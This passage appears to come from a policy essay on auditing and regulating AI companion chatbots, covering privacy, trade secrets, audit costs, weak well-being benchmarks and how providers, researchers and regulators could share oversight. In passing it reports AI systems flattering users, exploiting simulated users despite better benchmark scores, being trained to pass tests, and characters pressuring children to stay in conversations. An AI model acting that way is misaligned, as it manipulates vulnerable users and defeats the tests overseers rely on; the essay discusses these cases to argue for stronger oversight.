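OpenAI released the April 2025 update of GPT-4o although some of its own testers had doubts, which outsiders learned of only afterwards. A compulsory evaluation would not depend on a provider's willingness to look for problems. It would also help careful providers, who could show that their chatbots behave better than their rivals'.

The Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Proposed EU KIDS Act* (7 December 2026) applies this argument to children. The institute, which campaigns for stricter control of AI, supports the European Commission's plan to cover companions and general chatbots in one law. It wants the protections to be "independently verified and enforceable in practice". Independent verification matters particularly here because the proposal requires providers to assess for themselves whether children could become emotionally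 dependent on their products, even when they profit from long conversations.

The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Friend or Tool?* (2025) also argues that self-regulation is not enough when children's safety is at stake. It recommends that large developers agree on minimum protections with smaller platforms, since teenagers will find the platform with the weakest protections, and that companies show their safeguards work in languages other than English, which most of the tests described so far have not examined.

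Privacy is the most serious objection. Someone who confided in a chatbot did not agree to let an auditor read the conversation. Removing names helps only partly, because a long conversation about a divorce and a sick parent may still identify the writer. In a copyright case, a federal court ordered OpenAI to give news publishers' lawyers 20 million conversations with identifying details removed, despite the company's privacy objections. But auditors can learn a lot without users' conversations by using test accounts and checking the provider's statistics. When they need real conversations, they can ask volunteers to share theirs.

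Providers can also fairly object that reward weights and A/B results are trade secrets, since a rival could learn from them which changes make a chatbot more popular. That is a good reason not to publish everything, but a weak reason to withhold it from a regulator that, like the FTC, must keep it confidential. OpenAI's support for audits in California suggests that it could accept some inspection.

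Cost matters more for small providers. A $200,000 audit would take 0.4% of the $50 million in annual revenue that Character.AI once projected, but 20% for a start-up with annual revenue of $1 million. ITIF, which counted nearly 100 state bills on chatbot safety by August 2026, prefers transparency, industry standards and targeted safeguards. Basing audit requirements on the number of users and the kind of product, rather than the number of employees, would exempt a small homework helper but still cover a romantic companion that five people run for three million users.

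The hardest objection to answer is that the measures aren't ready. No benchmark has been shown to predict loneliness or dependence, so a compulsory pass mark could give parents false confidence. Providers would also train their models to pass it. The model that Williams and colleagues trained with added safety data scored better on benchmarks but still exploited some simulated users. Certifying chatbots as good for well-being now would therefore be a mistake. Evaluators can already check simpler things, such as whether a character tries to stop a child from leaving a conversation, and compulsory access to data would help researchers develop better measures of the rest.

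### How to divide the work

Providers should keep doing the measuring that only they can do, but they should also have to disclose how they do it. For each major release, a provider could file a short record of the reward signals it used and which of them dominated, the figures it used to compare candidate models, the harms it tested for and the objections its staff raised. The provider would give the regulator the full record and publish a summary.

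For the GPT-4o update of April 2025, such a record would have shown that users' ratings had become a reward in training, that more people came back daily, and that the team responsible for tone thought something was off. A regulator could ask why the return visits had counted for more than that team's concern without understanding reinforcement learning. The record might make staff more careful about what they write down, so the law would also need to protect employees who report omissions by a provider.

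Researchers need access to usage data whether or not the provider likes their question. A regulator could vet the researchers and their plans, as the EU does. They would then send their analysis to a secure system that holds the data and receive only totals, with small groups removed. The provider could check the results for personal information but could not delay publication because it disliked the findings. Linking usage data to surveys about loneliness should still require each participant's consent.

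Government institutes are well placed to develop the tests and to keep some of them secret so that providers can't train for them. Independent auditors could run these tests on finished products, including their memory and notifications. The regulator could assign the auditors, and a levy on larger providers could pay for them. Injured people would still seek compensation in court, where a false statement in a provider's record would be useful evidence.

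The regulator must also be able to require changes, and the evidence it needs should depend on what users would lose. If an auditor finds that a character begs children to stay, the regulator can order the company to stop this within weeks, because users would lose almost nothing. If there is only weak evidence that a new memory feature makes adults lonelier, the regulator should first order a longer comparison between users with and without the feature. Removing a companion's personality requires much stronger evidence and, except in an emergency, advance notice. Many Replika users were distraught when the app abruptly dropped erotic role-play in February 2023, the same month as the Italian order.

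The FTC could do some of this without a new law. The statute behind its September 2025 orders also lets it require annual reports, so it could ask the same questions every year and include the smaller companion apps it left out.
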